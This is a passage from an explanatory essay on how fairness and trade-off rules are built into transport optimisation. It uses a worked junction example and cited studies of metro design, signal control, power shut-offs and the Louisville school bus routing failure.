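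Max-min can also impose surprisingly large losses on people who are only slightly better off than the worst-off. In *Operationalizing Social Justice Theories in Transport Resource Allocation*, Qiu, Rey and Waller used several fairness rules to divide a fixed bus fleet among routes in Canberra's southern suburbs. They measured how many jobs residents of 18 areas could reach within 75 minutes. Compared with the plan that maximized total job access, max-min raised the number from 34,031 to 41,322 in the worst-served area and from 34,254 to 88,872 in another badly served area. About 2,500 people live in those two areas. Residents of six other areas, about 14,300 people, could reach fewer jobs, and in one of those areas the number fell from 119,003 to 41,506.

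The average resident could reach 7.5 per cent fewer jobs. The fifth of residents with the least access could reach about 18 per cent fewer, based on the figures for each area, even though the rule is meant to protect the disadvantaged. Once one area sets the minimum at 41,322, keeping any other area far above it does not improve the objective. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst position, then the third and so on, but still puts any gain for the worst-off ahead of any loss for everyone else.

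### Rules in between

Raising each wait to a power p before adding gives a range of compromises:

minimise w₁ᵖ + w₂ᵖ + … + wₙᵖ

With p = 1, this minimizes the total, and as p grows it approaches max-min. The sums quickly become very large, so the table gives the p-th root of the average instead, which ranks the plans in the same order and is measured in seconds.

| Power | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Winner |
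|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 30.7 | 27.1 | 35.0 | B |
| p = 2 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 35.0 | B |
| p = 3 | 49.3 | 34.7 | 35.0 | B |
| p = 4 | 54.2 | 38.3 | 35.0 | C |
| Longest wait only | 80.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | C |

The switch from B to C comes just below p = 3.1. The calculation assumes that everyone in a group waits for the group's average time. At a real junction, waits also vary within each group, and this variation matters more when p is high.

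The power p sets how much the longest waits count. One wait of 60 seconds is as bad as three waits of 20 seconds when p = 1, nine when p = 2 and 81 when p = 4. No detector or simulator can supply the right value of p, because people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about p. A survey can record how residents would compare long and short waits, but somebody has to decide whose answers to use and how to combine them. In practice, a developer may settle the question by choosing p = 2 because squares are mathematically convenient.

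A similar family exists for benefits, under the name of alpha-fairness:

maximise the sum of uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or of log uᵢ when α = 1

It is one of several rules for sharing the capacity of networks that Riehl, Makridis and Kouvelas (2024) mention in *Quantitative Fairness*. Setting α to 0 gives the largest total, and a very large α gives max-min. The case α = 1 is called proportional fairness, and the idea behind it is that a gain matters in proportion to what someone already has. Suppose a bus company has three possible networks for two towns of equal size:

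| Jobs within reach | North town | South town | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | Largest total |
| Network 2 | 80,000 | 14,000 | Proportional fairness |
| Network 3 | 50,000 | 15,000 | Max-min |

Moving from network 2 to network 1 would give the north 25 per cent more jobs and the south 29 per cent fewer. Moving to network 3 would give the south 7 per cent more and the north 37.5 per cent fewer. In both cases the percentage loss exceeds the percentage gain, which makes network 2 proportionally fair.

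Proportional fairness compares percentage changes, which only make sense if zero has a clear meaning. Zero jobs within reach has one, but a wait must first be converted into a benefit, for instance by subtracting it from a chosen limit. The choice of limit can change the result. At the junction, proportional fairness favours plan B with a limit of 120 seconds but ranks plan C above it with a limit of 61 seconds, even though everyone's wait under each plan is the same.

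The generalised Gini index gives people priority by rank. If u₍₁₎ is the benefit to the worst-off, u₍₂₎ the benefit to the next worst-off and so on, the rule is

maximise a₁u₍₁₎ + a₂u₍₂₎ + … + aₙu₍ₙ₎, with a₁ > a₂ > … > aₙ

For waits, the longest wait gets the largest weight, and a lower score is better. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ for the junction's four groups, plan A scores 126, plan B 88 and plan C 66, so C is the best plan under this rule. The rule counts the 900 main-road drivers as one group, with no more influence than the 100 side-street drivers. Its main weakness is that the weights depend only on the order of the waits. A group that waits one second longer than the next gets twice the weight, just as it would if it waited ten minutes longer.

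The rule is also easy to reverse by mistake when writing it as a formula. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Transport Network Design through Reinforcement Learning*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2023) write that the group with the most benefit gets the lowest weight. But their printed formula sorts the groups from most benefit to least and pairs them with decreasing weights, which would favour the best-off. Their results look fairer than those from the ordinary objective, so their software probably follows the written description, but a contractor working from the formula alone could build a system that does the opposite of what the city asked for.

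### Equal shares and minimum standards

Someone who believes that people with equal claims should get the same can minimise the differences between them:

minimise the sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all pairs of people

Researchers often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which divides the average difference between two people by twice the mean. It is 0 when everyone gets the same. For waits at the junction, it is 0.45 under plan A, 0.21 under plan B and 0 under plan C.

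Suppose the engineers also propose a plan D that makes everybody wait 90 seconds. Its Gini coefficient is 0, so the rule scores it the same as plan C, although everyone would be worse off than under any of the other three plans. Adding a minute to every wait under plan B would cut its coefficient from 0.21 to 0.07 and help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A defender can reply that equality is one value among several, and that nobody would pursue it without also caring how long people wait. That is a good reply for a person, but an optimiser improves only what its objective measures. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos make the same point about metro lines in *Smart Transportation Without Neurons* (2026). Sharing is perfectly equal when every group gets nothing, so they used the generalised Gini index instead.

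The problem matters because equality is the idea of fairness that traffic researchers most often measure, according to Riehl and colleagues in *Towards fair roads*. They also report that equality conflicts with efficiency more than other ideas of fairness do.

A sufficiency rule guarantees everyone an acceptable minimum and then pursues some other goal, such as the smallest total:

minimise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, with every wᵢ ≤ L

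The rationale is that inequality matters much less once everyone has enough. But the result can depend heavily on the limit, L. If nobody may wait more than 60 seconds on average, plan B wins. A limit of 59 seconds rules out plan B and leaves only plan C, and no plan meets a limit of 30. If no plan meets the limit, an engineer may decide to minimise the number of people above it. This can be worse than having no limit, because the easiest way to reduce that number is to help those just over the limit and abandon those furthest above it.

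Qiu and colleagues tried a minimum in Canberra too. They multiplied the number of jobs within reach of each area by an index of its social and economic conditions, to approximate the jobs that residents might get. They required this adjusted figure to be at least 21,000 everywhere. The average resident could then reach 5.6 per cent fewer jobs than under the plan that maximised the total. The researchers set the minimum about 25 per cent above the lowest value under that plan, so it reflects what looked like a reasonable improvement on the existing buses and may have little to do with how many jobs a person needs within reach.

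### What is shared, and among whom

Applying a fairness rule requires deciding what is being shared and who shares it. In *Quantitative Fairness*, Riehl and colleagues treat these decisions as separate from the choice of rule, and they can matter just as much.

A traffic signal can divide green time equally between streets, equally among cars, or so that drivers on each street wait equally long, and these rules can give different splits. Suppose two streets meet at a signal, with 900 cars an hour on one and 100 on the other, and one car can pass every two seconds of green. Ignoring the time lost in changing, an equal split between streets gives each one 30 minutes of green an hour. Exactly 900 cars can then get through on the busy street, so any surge leaves a queue that never clears, while the other street's green is mostly empty. An equal split among cars would give the quiet street six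 minutes an hour, and its drivers would wait much longer for a green. Equal waits require a split somewhere in between.

Access has the same ambiguity. Another of Qiu and colleagues' Canberra plans gave extra weight to areas with high unemployment. Residents of the worst-served area could then reach 26,653 jobs, compared with 34,031 under the plan that sought the largest total access, because the areas with high unemployment were not the ones with poor buses. A council might accept that result if it wants to help unemployed people, but not if it wants to improve the worst bus service.

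Comparing group averages can hide large differences within the groups. Suppose half the users of the invented junction come from a northern neighbourhood and half from a southern one, with the same mix of drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians in each. Under plan A, users from both neighbourhoods wait 30.7 seconds on average, so a council that audited its signals by neighbourhood would find no inequality, even though pedestrians wait eight times as long as main-road drivers.

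Comparing individuals avoids this but raises privacy problems, since the operator has to track people from one journey to the next. The result also depends on how long the operator tracks them. Somebody always waits while others go during a single signal cycle. Over a year, someone who drives through the junction four days a week and walks across it on the fifth waits 28 seconds on average under plan B, while her neighbour who always walks waits 60.

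The period over which fairness is measured also causes a technical problem for reinforcement learning, because a reward function scores each step and adds up the scores. Suppose a system acts twice, and each time it can give 10 units to one of two groups or 4 units to each, since splitting wastes some. If the reward at each step is the smaller of the two groups' shares, splitting both times scores 4 + 4 = 8, while giving everything to one group at each step scores 0. The system therefore learns to split, and each group ends up with 8 units, when taking turns would have given them 10 each. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fairness in Transport Network Design* that earlier work on metro lines had this flaw, because applying the generalised Gini index to the reward at every step does not optimise the index for the finished line.

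### Metro lines for rich and poor districts

The most direct comparison of fairness rewards comes from the 2026 metro experiments of Michailidis and colleagues. They divided Xi'an and Amsterdam into grids and sorted the squares into five groups by house price. A learning system then built a new line square by square, within a budget and a maximum number of stations. For Xi'an, which already had two lines in the simulation, they used a month of data from 25 million mobile phones to estimate how many people travel between each pair of squares. They had no such data for Amsterdam, so they used a general formula based on distance and how often people visit places.

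They trained the system on four rewards, with ten runs of each. One reward counted all the travel demand the line served. Two used the generalised Gini index, with weights that fell by half or by three quarters from one group to the next. The last, which they describe as Rawlsian, counted only demand from the fifth of the city with the lowest house prices.

Lines designed to maximise total demand served the most travel, but they served expensive districts more than cheap ones, especially in Amsterdam, where expensive housing dominates the centre. The Gini rewards produced more even shares but served less total demand, and steeper weights strengthened both effects. The effect of the Rawlsian reward depended on the city. In Xi'an, where rich and poor districts are more mixed, a line designed for the poorest fifth also served the other groups well. In Amsterdam, where the cheapest districts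 cluster in the south-east, the line benefited almost only those districts.

House prices are a rough way to identify poor people. A tenant in a small flat on an expensive street counts as rich, and people with low incomes may move away if a new station pushes up rents. The Rawlsian reward also depends on who counts as worst off. The 2026 experiments define this by the lowest house prices, whereas the 2023 study used the group whose travel the existing network served least, and these may not be the same people.

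The search method also made a large difference. With the Rawlsian reward in Xi'an, a simple method that always takes the best next step scored 6.7, a genetic algorithm scored 11.1, and the two learning methods scored 14.7 and 16.4. A city that adopted this reward but used the simple method would have given its poorest districts less than half of the possible benefit. But with the steeper Gini reward in Amsterdam, the genetic algorithm beat both learning methods. Scores under different rewards are not comparable, so these results do not show how much less demand a fairer line would serve in total.

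*Fair Transport Network Design using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Michailidis, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which lines designed for Amsterdam with a Gini reward gave the five groups nearly equal benefits but served 20 per cent less demand in total. The search may have missed better lines, with or without the Gini reward, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller.

### When fairness has a price

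Economists call this kind of loss the price of fairness:

(total under the fair plan − smallest possible total) / smallest possible total

For benefits, the price of fairness is the percentage by which the fair plan's total falls short of the largest possible total. The price of max-min is 29 per cent at the junction and was 7.5 per cent in Canberra. The price is never negative, because no plan can have a total below the smallest possible one. It is zero only if one of the fairest plans also has the smallest total.

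*Towards Fair and Efficient Public Transportation* (Bullinger, Elkind and Latifian, 2025) shows that a conflict can arise in a very simple setting. A bus runs along a straight road with seven possible stops, at 0, 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 15, and there is money for six. Two passengers travel from 0 to 15. Four others start at 1 and travel to 4, 7, 10 and 13 respectively. Suppose walking takes 1 unit of time per unit of distance and riding takes ½. Leaving out the stop at 0 gives the lowest total travel time, which is 31.

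The two long-distance passengers are a third of all passengers, so Bullinger and colleagues' definition of fairness entitles them to a third of the six stops. With just two stops, at 0 and 15, each would have a cost of 7.5 instead of 8, so they have a legitimate complaint. Leaving out the stop at 4 instead removes the complaint and raises the total to 31.5. The price of fairness is therefore only 1.6 per cent, though the passenger to 4 now has to walk. Bullinger and colleagues also prove that whenever a fair choice of stops exists, at least one fair choice cannot be improved for any passenger without harming another. Fairness in their sense may therefore raise the total, but it need not involve the waste of plan D.

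Other transport research also finds that fairness involves a trade-off. *Towards Equitable Rail Service Allocation Through Fairness-Oriented Timetabling in Liberalized Markets* (2025) reports that timetables designed for revenue earned more than those designed for any of three equality measures. Given such results, it seems surprising that two recent traffic experiments report more fairness with no loss of efficiency.

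In the first, Islam and Li (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control*, simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs where self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Instead of following traffic lights, each self-driving car near a junction decides whether to stop or go, which also affects the human drivers behind it. Its reward at each step is

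reward for clearing its own queue − 0.2 × variance of queue lengths − 0.5 × risk of conflict

with a further penalty if a safety mechanism has to override an unsafe move. The variance term is there for fairness. It is largest when one approach has a long queue and the others have short ones.

Islam and Li ran the simulation ten times for each share of self-driving cars. They measured neglect as the longest period in which the average wait on any one approach stayed above 60 seconds. With 90 per cent self-driving cars, this period was 140 seconds under their controller, against 375 under an earlier learned controller and the full 500 seconds measured under ordinary signals. Their controller also had the lowest average wait of the three, at 3.7 seconds against 7.1 for signals. Islam and Li conclude that fairness did not reduce efficiency.

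The results do not contradict the general rule, because neither of the other controllers was the most efficient possible. They also do not show that the fairness term caused the improvement. The new controller differs from the earlier one in other ways, including the information it receives about possible conflicts, and its share of unsafe moves fell from 21 to 3 per cent. Fewer blocked movements could explain much of the shorter wait. To measure how the fairness term affects the average wait, Islam and Li would need to train the same controller with the fairness weight set to 0 and to several other values, and compare the results.

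The variance term is also open to objection because variance is lowest when all queues are equally long, however long they are. It falls when a quiet street's queue grows to match a busy street's, so a lone driver on the quiet street might have to wait for others to join her. The measured results suggest this was uncommon in the simulation, perhaps because each car also had an incentive to clear its own queue.

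For the second experiment, *FairSCOSCA*, Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) modified an approximation of Sydney's SCATS and a similar system called SCOOT, whose exact workings are trade secrets. The ordinary version gives extra green to whichever phase uses its green time most fully. Version 1 reduces this extra green when vehicles on the other approaches have built up a lot of waiting time:

extra green = λ × [a × difference in use − (1 − a) × waiting penalty]

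Here λ sets the size of the adjustments, a is a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty grows exponentially with the waiting time. Version 2 shortens a green when a vehicle has just arrived at a red light and faces a long wait, and gives the time back in the next cycle. They simulated the afternoon peak at five junctions in the German town of Esslingen, 20 times for each controller. Delays are in seconds:

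| Result | Ordinary | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 127.3 | 114.3 | 128.6 |
| Longest delay | 877.9 | 852.3 | 808.2 |
| Gini coefficient of delays | 0.509 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Median delay, main road | 115.4 | 98.0 | 115.0 |
| Median delay, side roads | 137.7 | 128.9 | 140.5 |

Version 1 improved every row, but the fairness gains are small. The longest delay varied by about 300 seconds from run to run, so a fall of 26 seconds is weak evidence of improvement. Riehl and colleagues also count average delay and total travel time among their four fairness measures, although most people would call those two efficiency measures.

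Whether version 1 is fairer depends on whether individual vehicles or groups of drivers are compared. Delays became slightly more equal among individual vehicles, but the gap between main-road and side-road drivers grew from 22 to 31 seconds. Both groups were better off, so an operator who rejected version 1 because of the gap would be levelling down. According to other figures in the same paper, version 1 raised the average delay by 8 seconds on the main road and 3 on the side roads, which narrows the gap. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the table. If they were right, the narrower gap that Riehl and colleagues welcome would have come from making both groups wait longer.

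If the table is right, version 1 made traffic faster and slightly more equal, and the formula may explain why. Setting a to 1 removes the penalty and restores the ordinary version, so the modification widened the choice of controllers. Riehl and colleagues then tuned all of them for the lowest average delay. They used the accumulated waiting time as extra information to improve efficiency, and the slightly fairer result was a by-product.

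The price of fairness can also disappear, or seem to, when the existing signals waste green time that a neglected side street could use. Neglecting a street can itself increase total delay, for example when its queue grows until it blocks the junction behind it. A good enough optimiser would clear that queue sooner even without a fairness term. An operator who is told that fairness adds no delay should check whether the comparison was with the current signals or with the most efficient plan anyone could find.

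### Taking turns with power cuts

Electricity companies in California and elsewhere sometimes switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting wildfires. Choosing which lines to switch off is an optimisation problem in which the company wants to reduce the fire risk while cutting off as few customers as possible. Unlike a driver who waits a few seconds longer, a household may lose power for days, and may be cut off again the next time the wind rises.

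Suppose one power line serves a town with 1,000 homes, another serves a town with 1,100, and switching off either would reduce the risk by the same amount. A system that minimises the number of homes cut off will switch off the smaller town's line every time. After ten windy spells, the smaller town has lost power ten times and the larger one never has, though each decision looked reasonable on its own.

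A fairness term can take account of earlier cuts. For example, the company could choose the town with the lower value of

homes × (1 + 0.2 × number of earlier shut-offs)

In the first windy spell the scores are 1,000 and 1,100, so the smaller town loses power. In the second, the smaller town's score is 1,200, so the larger town loses power. The shut-offs keep alternating, and after ten windy spells each town has had five. The total number of homes cut off rises from 10,000 to 10,500, so the price of fairness is 5 per cent.

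The choice of 0.2 is as much a matter of judgement as the choice of p was at the junction. With 0.01 instead, the smaller town would lose power in all ten spells, because even after nine shut-offs its score would be only 1,090. Even if the towns lose power equally often, one may be harmed far more, for example if many of its residents depend on electrically powered medical equipment. A count of homes does not measure that difference.

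## Combining goals through weights and limits

An operator usually has goals of different kinds, such as short waits, low emissions and safe crossings, and improving one often makes another worse. The most common way to handle this is a weighted sum, which multiplies each goal by a number for its importance and adds the results:

score = weight₁ × goal₁ + weight₂ × goal₂ + …

### Weights as exchange rates

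A weight may look like a share of the operator's concern, but it works as an exchange rate. Suppose that at the invented junction a pedestrian's second counts w times as much as anyone else's. The plans then have these scores per hour, and lower is better:

- Plan A: 27,000 + 16,000w
- Plan B: 26,000 + 12,000w
- Plan C: 42,000 + 7,000w

Moving from plan B to plan C saves pedestrians 5,000 seconds and adds 16,000 seconds for everyone else, or 3.2 seconds for each second saved. Plan B therefore scores best when w is below 3.2, and plan C when it is above. Plan A never scores best, because pedestrians and the other travellers as a group both wait longer under it than under plan B.

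A council that would struggle to choose between a pedestrian weight of 3 and 4 could more easily say whether it would delay other people by 3.2 seconds to save a pedestrian one second. It doesn't need a precise weight, since every weight below 3.2 leads to the same plan.

A weight means little without its units. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller at a simulated junction on the reward

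α × vehicles served − (1 − α) × carbon emissions

with emissions in grams per second. (Their printed formula has a plus sign, but presumably emissions enter as a negative number.) They tried nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.7 worked best. That seems to put 70 per cent of the importance on serving vehicles, but it makes one more vehicle worth only 2.3 extra grams a second. In a sample five-second step, four vehicles pass and emissions run at about 76 grams a second, so the vehicles add 2.8 to the score and the carbon subtracts 23. Had emissions been in kilograms, the same 0.7 would have made the controller practically ignore them.

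Developers often rescale each goal so that the best available plan gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The result then depends on which plans are available. For example, suppose pedestrians' delay and everyone else's delay have equal weight, and lower scores are better. Among plans A, B and C, plan B has the best score, with 0.56 against 1.00 for plan C. If the engineers add plan D, which makes everyone wait 90 seconds, plan B scores 0.45 and plan C has the best score, with 0.20. Nobody would choose plan D, but its long delays shrink the rescaled difference between plans B and C for other travellers.

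### Plans that no weight can select

If each group's wait is a separate goal, Plans A, B and C all belong to the Pareto set, which contains the plans that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Plan D does not belong to it, because everyone would be better off under any of the other plans. A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a plan from the Pareto set, but it may never select some plans in the set, whatever the weights.

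Suppose the engineers find another plan, E, and the council cares only about main-road drivers and pedestrians:

| Plan | Main-road drivers' wait (seconds) | Pedestrians' wait (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 |
| B | 20 | 60 |
| E | 25 | 55 |
| C | 35 | 35 |

No other plan is better than E for both groups, but no weighted sum of their waits selects it. If the score is the drivers' wait plus w times the pedestrians' wait, E beats plan B only when w is above 1, and beats plan C only when w is below ½. On a graph of the two waits, E lies above the straight line between B and C, and a weighted sum never selects a plan in that position. A limit can select E, for example by minimising the drivers' wait while keeping the pedestrians' wait to at most 55 seconds.

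This matters little if the operator can mix plans. Running plan B for 40 minutes of each hour and plan C for the other 20 gives drivers an average wait of 25 seconds and pedestrians about 52 seconds, which is better than plan E. A city cannot alternate between two metro lines, so for lasting decisions a weighted sum can miss a good compromise.

### Putting a price on time

Planners comparing large projects usually express the weights in money. If an hour saved is worth £10 and a tonne of carbon has a price, they can combine time, emissions and building costs into one total. Richer people will generally pay more to save an hour, so planners have to decide whether the value of time should rise with income.

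At the junction, this could change which plan wins. Plan A beats plan B if main-road drivers' time is valued at more than about 1.56 times everyone else's. Drivers from a wealthy suburb could then get priority because of their incomes, even though the waits under each plan haven't changed.

Official guidance mostly avoids this by using averages. Britain's Transport Analysis Guidance applies national values to commuting and leisure trips, so an hour saved counts the same in a rich town as in a poor one. The US Department of Transportation's 2016 guidance values local personal travel at half the national median household income per hour. Both allow values to differ by trip purpose. The values Britain adopted in 2017 were £9.95 for an hour of commuting and £4.54 for an hour of other private travel, in 2010 prices. If every car driver at the junction were commuting and everyone on foot or on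 a bus were going shopping, those values would favour plan A, even though the calculation doesn't use anyone's individual income.

The argument for market values of time, which rise with income, is that they reflect what people would give up. Say a city replaces a slow, free ferry with a bridge that saves an hour and costs £8 to cross. Poorer passengers would pay at most £5 to save that hour. With a standard value of £10 an hour, the appraisal shows each of them gaining £2, but at the value they place on the hour, they lose £3.

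That argument is weaker at a junction, where nobody pays for green time. A rich driver who gains ten seconds gives nothing to the pedestrian who loses them. Governments can help poorer people through taxes and benefits, as defenders of market values may reply, but the pedestrian gains nothing unless a government actually does so. Using one standard value of time for everyone counts each person's hour equally and prevents investment from going to rich areas merely because their residents would pay more.

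Distributional weights are a way to meet both concerns. The planner multiplies each person's gains and losses, including fares, by a number that is higher for poorer people. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the British Treasury's guide to appraisal, describes a weight of

(median income / person's income)^1.3

which is about 2.5 for someone on half the median income and 0.4 for someone on twice the median. If people value an hour at £5, £10 and £20 in proportion to their incomes, the weighted values are about £12, £10 and £8. That is close to a standard value, but the weights also apply to the toll, which counts as almost £20 for the poorer passengers, so the appraisal correctly shows them losing. The drawbacks are that planners need to know the users' incomes and have to defend the choice of 1.3. For dividing green time, where no money changes hands and no detector measures income, one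 standard value seems the most sensible choice.

### Choosing after seeing the plans

Setting weights before a search assumes that somebody knows how much each goal matters. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is rarely true and that weights set in advance can exclude worthwhile plans. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the system receives a separate reward for each goal and learns a set of control rules with different trade-offs, and people then choose one of them.

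The Pareto set can grow exponentially with the number of goals, and no council can compare thousands of metro lines. The method that Michailidis and colleagues first released in November 2024 shortens the list with Lorenz dominance, an idea from research on income inequality. The method sorts the groups' benefits from smallest to largest and keeps a running total. If two groups get 8 and 0, the running totals are 0 and 8. Moving three units to the worse-off group gives 5 and 3, with running totals of 3 and 8. The first total is now higher and the second is unchanged, so the method drops the original distribution.

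For waits, the running total starts with the longest wait, and lower is better. The junction's four groups give these totals:

| Plan | Longest wait | Two longest | Three longest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 140 | 200 | 210 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| C | 35 | 70 | 105 | 140 |

Plan C is at least as good as the others in every column, so it alone remains. An operator can make the test less strict with a number λ between 0 and 1. The method then compares

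λ × sorted values + (1 − λ) × running totals

The council sees only plan C when λ is 0, plans B and C when it is 0.5, and all three when it is 1. Whoever sets λ therefore makes a value judgement before the council does. Which plans the council sees also depends on how people are grouped. Counting each of the 1,400 people separately leaves plans B and C even when λ is 0, because plan B has the lower total wait.

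Michailidis and colleagues tested the method on metro planning in Xi'an and Amsterdam and report that it outperformed common multi-objective methods, particularly when there were many goals. They train a single neural network that takes the desired result for each group as an input, so the same network can produce different lines. This suits a metro line, which a council chooses once. For traffic signals, the council would have to choose a control rule in advance from simulated results, because it couldn't choose between options every five seconds.

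### Letting a language model compare outcomes

Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid both tuning weights and training a whole set of control rules. In their method, a person writes an instruction in ordinary language. For each pair of short traffic scenes from the simulator, a language model, gpt-4.1-nano, then picks the scene that fits the instruction better or marks the pair as uncertain.

Another program then learns a reward that agrees with the language model's choices, using the same logit model that planners apply to passengers' choices about bus journeys.

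One instruction was to improve the environmental impact while preserving throughput or reducing it only marginally. The resulting controller had similar throughput to the controller with the best hand-tuned weights but emitted slightly more carbon, about 65 grams a second compared with about 60. It did better than controllers trained on throughput or emissions alone. Each training run used about 20,000 comparisons and cost 10 to 20 US cents, and the method saved the work of testing nine weights.

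In another experiment, traffic was equal from all four directions, and the model was given different instructions about which to favour. When it was told to balance traffic, the two streets had nearly equal throughput. When it was told to prioritise north–south traffic because of buses, that direction got 58 per cent of the throughput. This rose to 77 per cent when the model was told to ensure high north–south throughput because there might be emergency vehicles.

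It is unclear whose preferences these results reflect. Zhao and colleagues wrote the instructions, as an operator would in a real city, but no person chose the figure of 58 per cent. It came from how the language model interpreted "prioritise", and another model, or a later version of the same one, might interpret the word differently. No bus passengers or drivers took part, and the study did not compare the model's choices with people's.

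The model could also judge only what the written scene descriptions included, such as queues, traffic density and emissions. The descriptions did not mention pedestrians or how many people were on each bus. The system discarded the pairs for which the model's judgement was uncertain, an average of 44 per cent. Many of these pairs probably showed almost identical scenes, but some may have involved close trade-offs, where a city most needs to know its own priorities.

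The learned reward still contains an exchange rate between vehicles and carbon. An operator could estimate it by testing how many extra grams of carbon cancel out the reward for one more vehicle. Without such a test, an engineer cannot tell a resident how the system weighs vehicles against carbon, as she easily could if the weights were 0.7 and 0.3.

### Strict order, limits and penalties

Some goals, such as keeping crossing streams of traffic apart, should have no exchange rate, so engineers put them first and optimise the rest.

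Ranking ordinary goals in strict order is riskier. If bus passengers come first and pedestrians second, plan B wins, and pedestrians' waits matter only if two plans tie on bus waits, which rarely happens. A planner can loosen the order by treating plans as tied when their bus waits are within 15 seconds of the best. Plan C then ties with plan B and wins because pedestrians wait less. With a tolerance of 14 seconds, plan B wins. The tolerance has as much influence as a weight, though few people would recognise it as one.

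An operator can instead optimise one goal and set limits on the others. Minimising vehicle delay alone favours plan A. If no group's average wait may exceed 70 seconds, the operator must reject plan A, under which pedestrians wait 80 seconds, and choose plan B. With a limit of 50 seconds, only plan C remains.

Limits are easier to explain in public than weights, but they also imply exchange rates. Tightening the limit from 70 seconds to 50 raises vehicle delay from 22,100 to 35,175 seconds an hour and saves pedestrians 5,000 seconds. An operator who makes this change accepts about 2.6 seconds of vehicle delay for each second that pedestrians save, perhaps without calculating it. Once every group is within the limit, shortening any group's wait further does not improve the score.

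These are hard limits, which rule a plan out entirely. A penalty only makes breaking the limit expensive:

vehicle delay + k × (seconds by which each group's average wait exceeds 50, added together)

Plan A exceeds the limit by 50 seconds in total: 10 each for side-street drivers and bus passengers, and 30 for pedestrians. Plan B exceeds it by 10. Plan A wins if k is below 170, plan B wins between 170 and about 1,307, and plan C wins above that. With k at 100, pedestrians would wait 80 seconds despite the 50-second limit.

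Someone must decide beforehand which hard limit to relax if no plan meets them all, for example when a crash closes a lane. If penalties replace the hard limits, the system can always produce a plan, but the operator may not notice that the plan breaks a limit. In reinforcement learning, a penalty in the reward discourages an action but doesn't prevent it, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to block the action separately, whatever the learned rule recommends.

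### The Louisville school buses

Even hard limits protect only what somebody has written down correctly. Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, learned this on 9 August 2023, when it introduced a new school choice plan, new start times and new bus routes. AlphaRoute, a Massachusetts company, had designed the routes and start times.

The main purpose was to manage with fewer drivers. The district had ended the previous school year with 731 bus routes, and staff expected to begin the new one with about 550 drivers. They also expected the school choice plan to add at least 100 routes. Staggering the start times would let each bus make several runs in a morning. In July, AlphaRoute reported a solution with 567 buses.

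Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023) report in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* that on the first day some children were never picked up and others got home at nearly 10 p.m. The district cancelled classes for more than a week. It later commissioned an audit, Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, which found that 68 per cent of recorded morning arrivals came after the bell. The share of late arrivals was 45 per cent at schools starting at 7.40 and 82 per cent at those starting at 9.40. This pattern fits delays that accumulated from run to run, though the satellite data may include some false readings.

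After reports blamed artificial intelligence, AlphaRoute said AI had "not once been a part of our work" with the Louisville school district, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*. Loller and colleagues write that the company had pitched both mathematical models and machine learning to school districts. The software used in Louisville was probably conventional mathematical optimisation. The distinction matters little here, because both kinds of system depend on the objective and limits that people give them.

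### What the routing requirements left out

AlphaRoute had asked the district to fill in a spreadsheet of objectives and limits, and then added notes of its own. The auditors compared the two. The question marks are the district's:

| Requirement | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds? | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | 10 seconds? | 5 seconds |
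| Arrival before the opening bell | 15–20 minutes? | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before afternoon dismissal | 15–20 minutes, ideally | 0 minutes |

For a run with 15 stops and 45 students, the district's figures allow 22.5 minutes for stopping and boarding, and AlphaRoute's allow just over 11. If the district was right, a bus making three such runs would be about 34 minutes late by the end of the morning. Neither set of figures seems to be based on timing real buses, and the question marks suggest that whoever filled in the form was guessing. The later arrival also left students too little time to eat school breakfast in the cafeteria.

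The objective also changed. The district wanted greater efficiency to improve students' experience, including later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's notes began with reducing the number of buses and kept later starts for some older students. Prismatic Services concludes that AlphaRoute ignored the concerns about crowding and long rides. That seems too harsh about crowding, because the notes also lowered the maximum load from 66 students to 60 for middle schools and 55 for high schools. But later starts were never a firm limit, and 28 of the district's 62 middle and high schools still began before 8.30.

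One allowance caused trouble because it was too broad. Buses could arrive up to 40 minutes before school or after dismissal. Some staff had meant this only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable in its drafts. An optimiser will use any unpenalised allowance that improves its score, so a planner who wants an exception to stay rare needs to penalise it or limit how often it happens.

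Other requirements were missing or incomplete. The form limited how far a child could walk to a stop but not which roads the child might have to cross, and some routes had children crossing multilane roads without a crosswalk. It had no questions about special needs transport, although children in wheelchairs take longer to board. Aaron Schecter, a researcher who had not examined AlphaRoute's software, told Loller and colleagues that a long walk to a stop might be "algorithmically correct" even though no parent would want a child walking that far at 6 a.m.

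The number of buses was also a poor proxy for the work involved. The plan gave most buses different runs in the morning and afternoon to use each one more fully. AlphaRoute believed this would cut the number of buses by 10 per cent. Between December 2022 and December 2023, the district's bus mileage rose by 45 per cent. The auditors attribute this partly to the separate runs and partly to less use of depots where children change buses, though they note that the district was also transporting more students.

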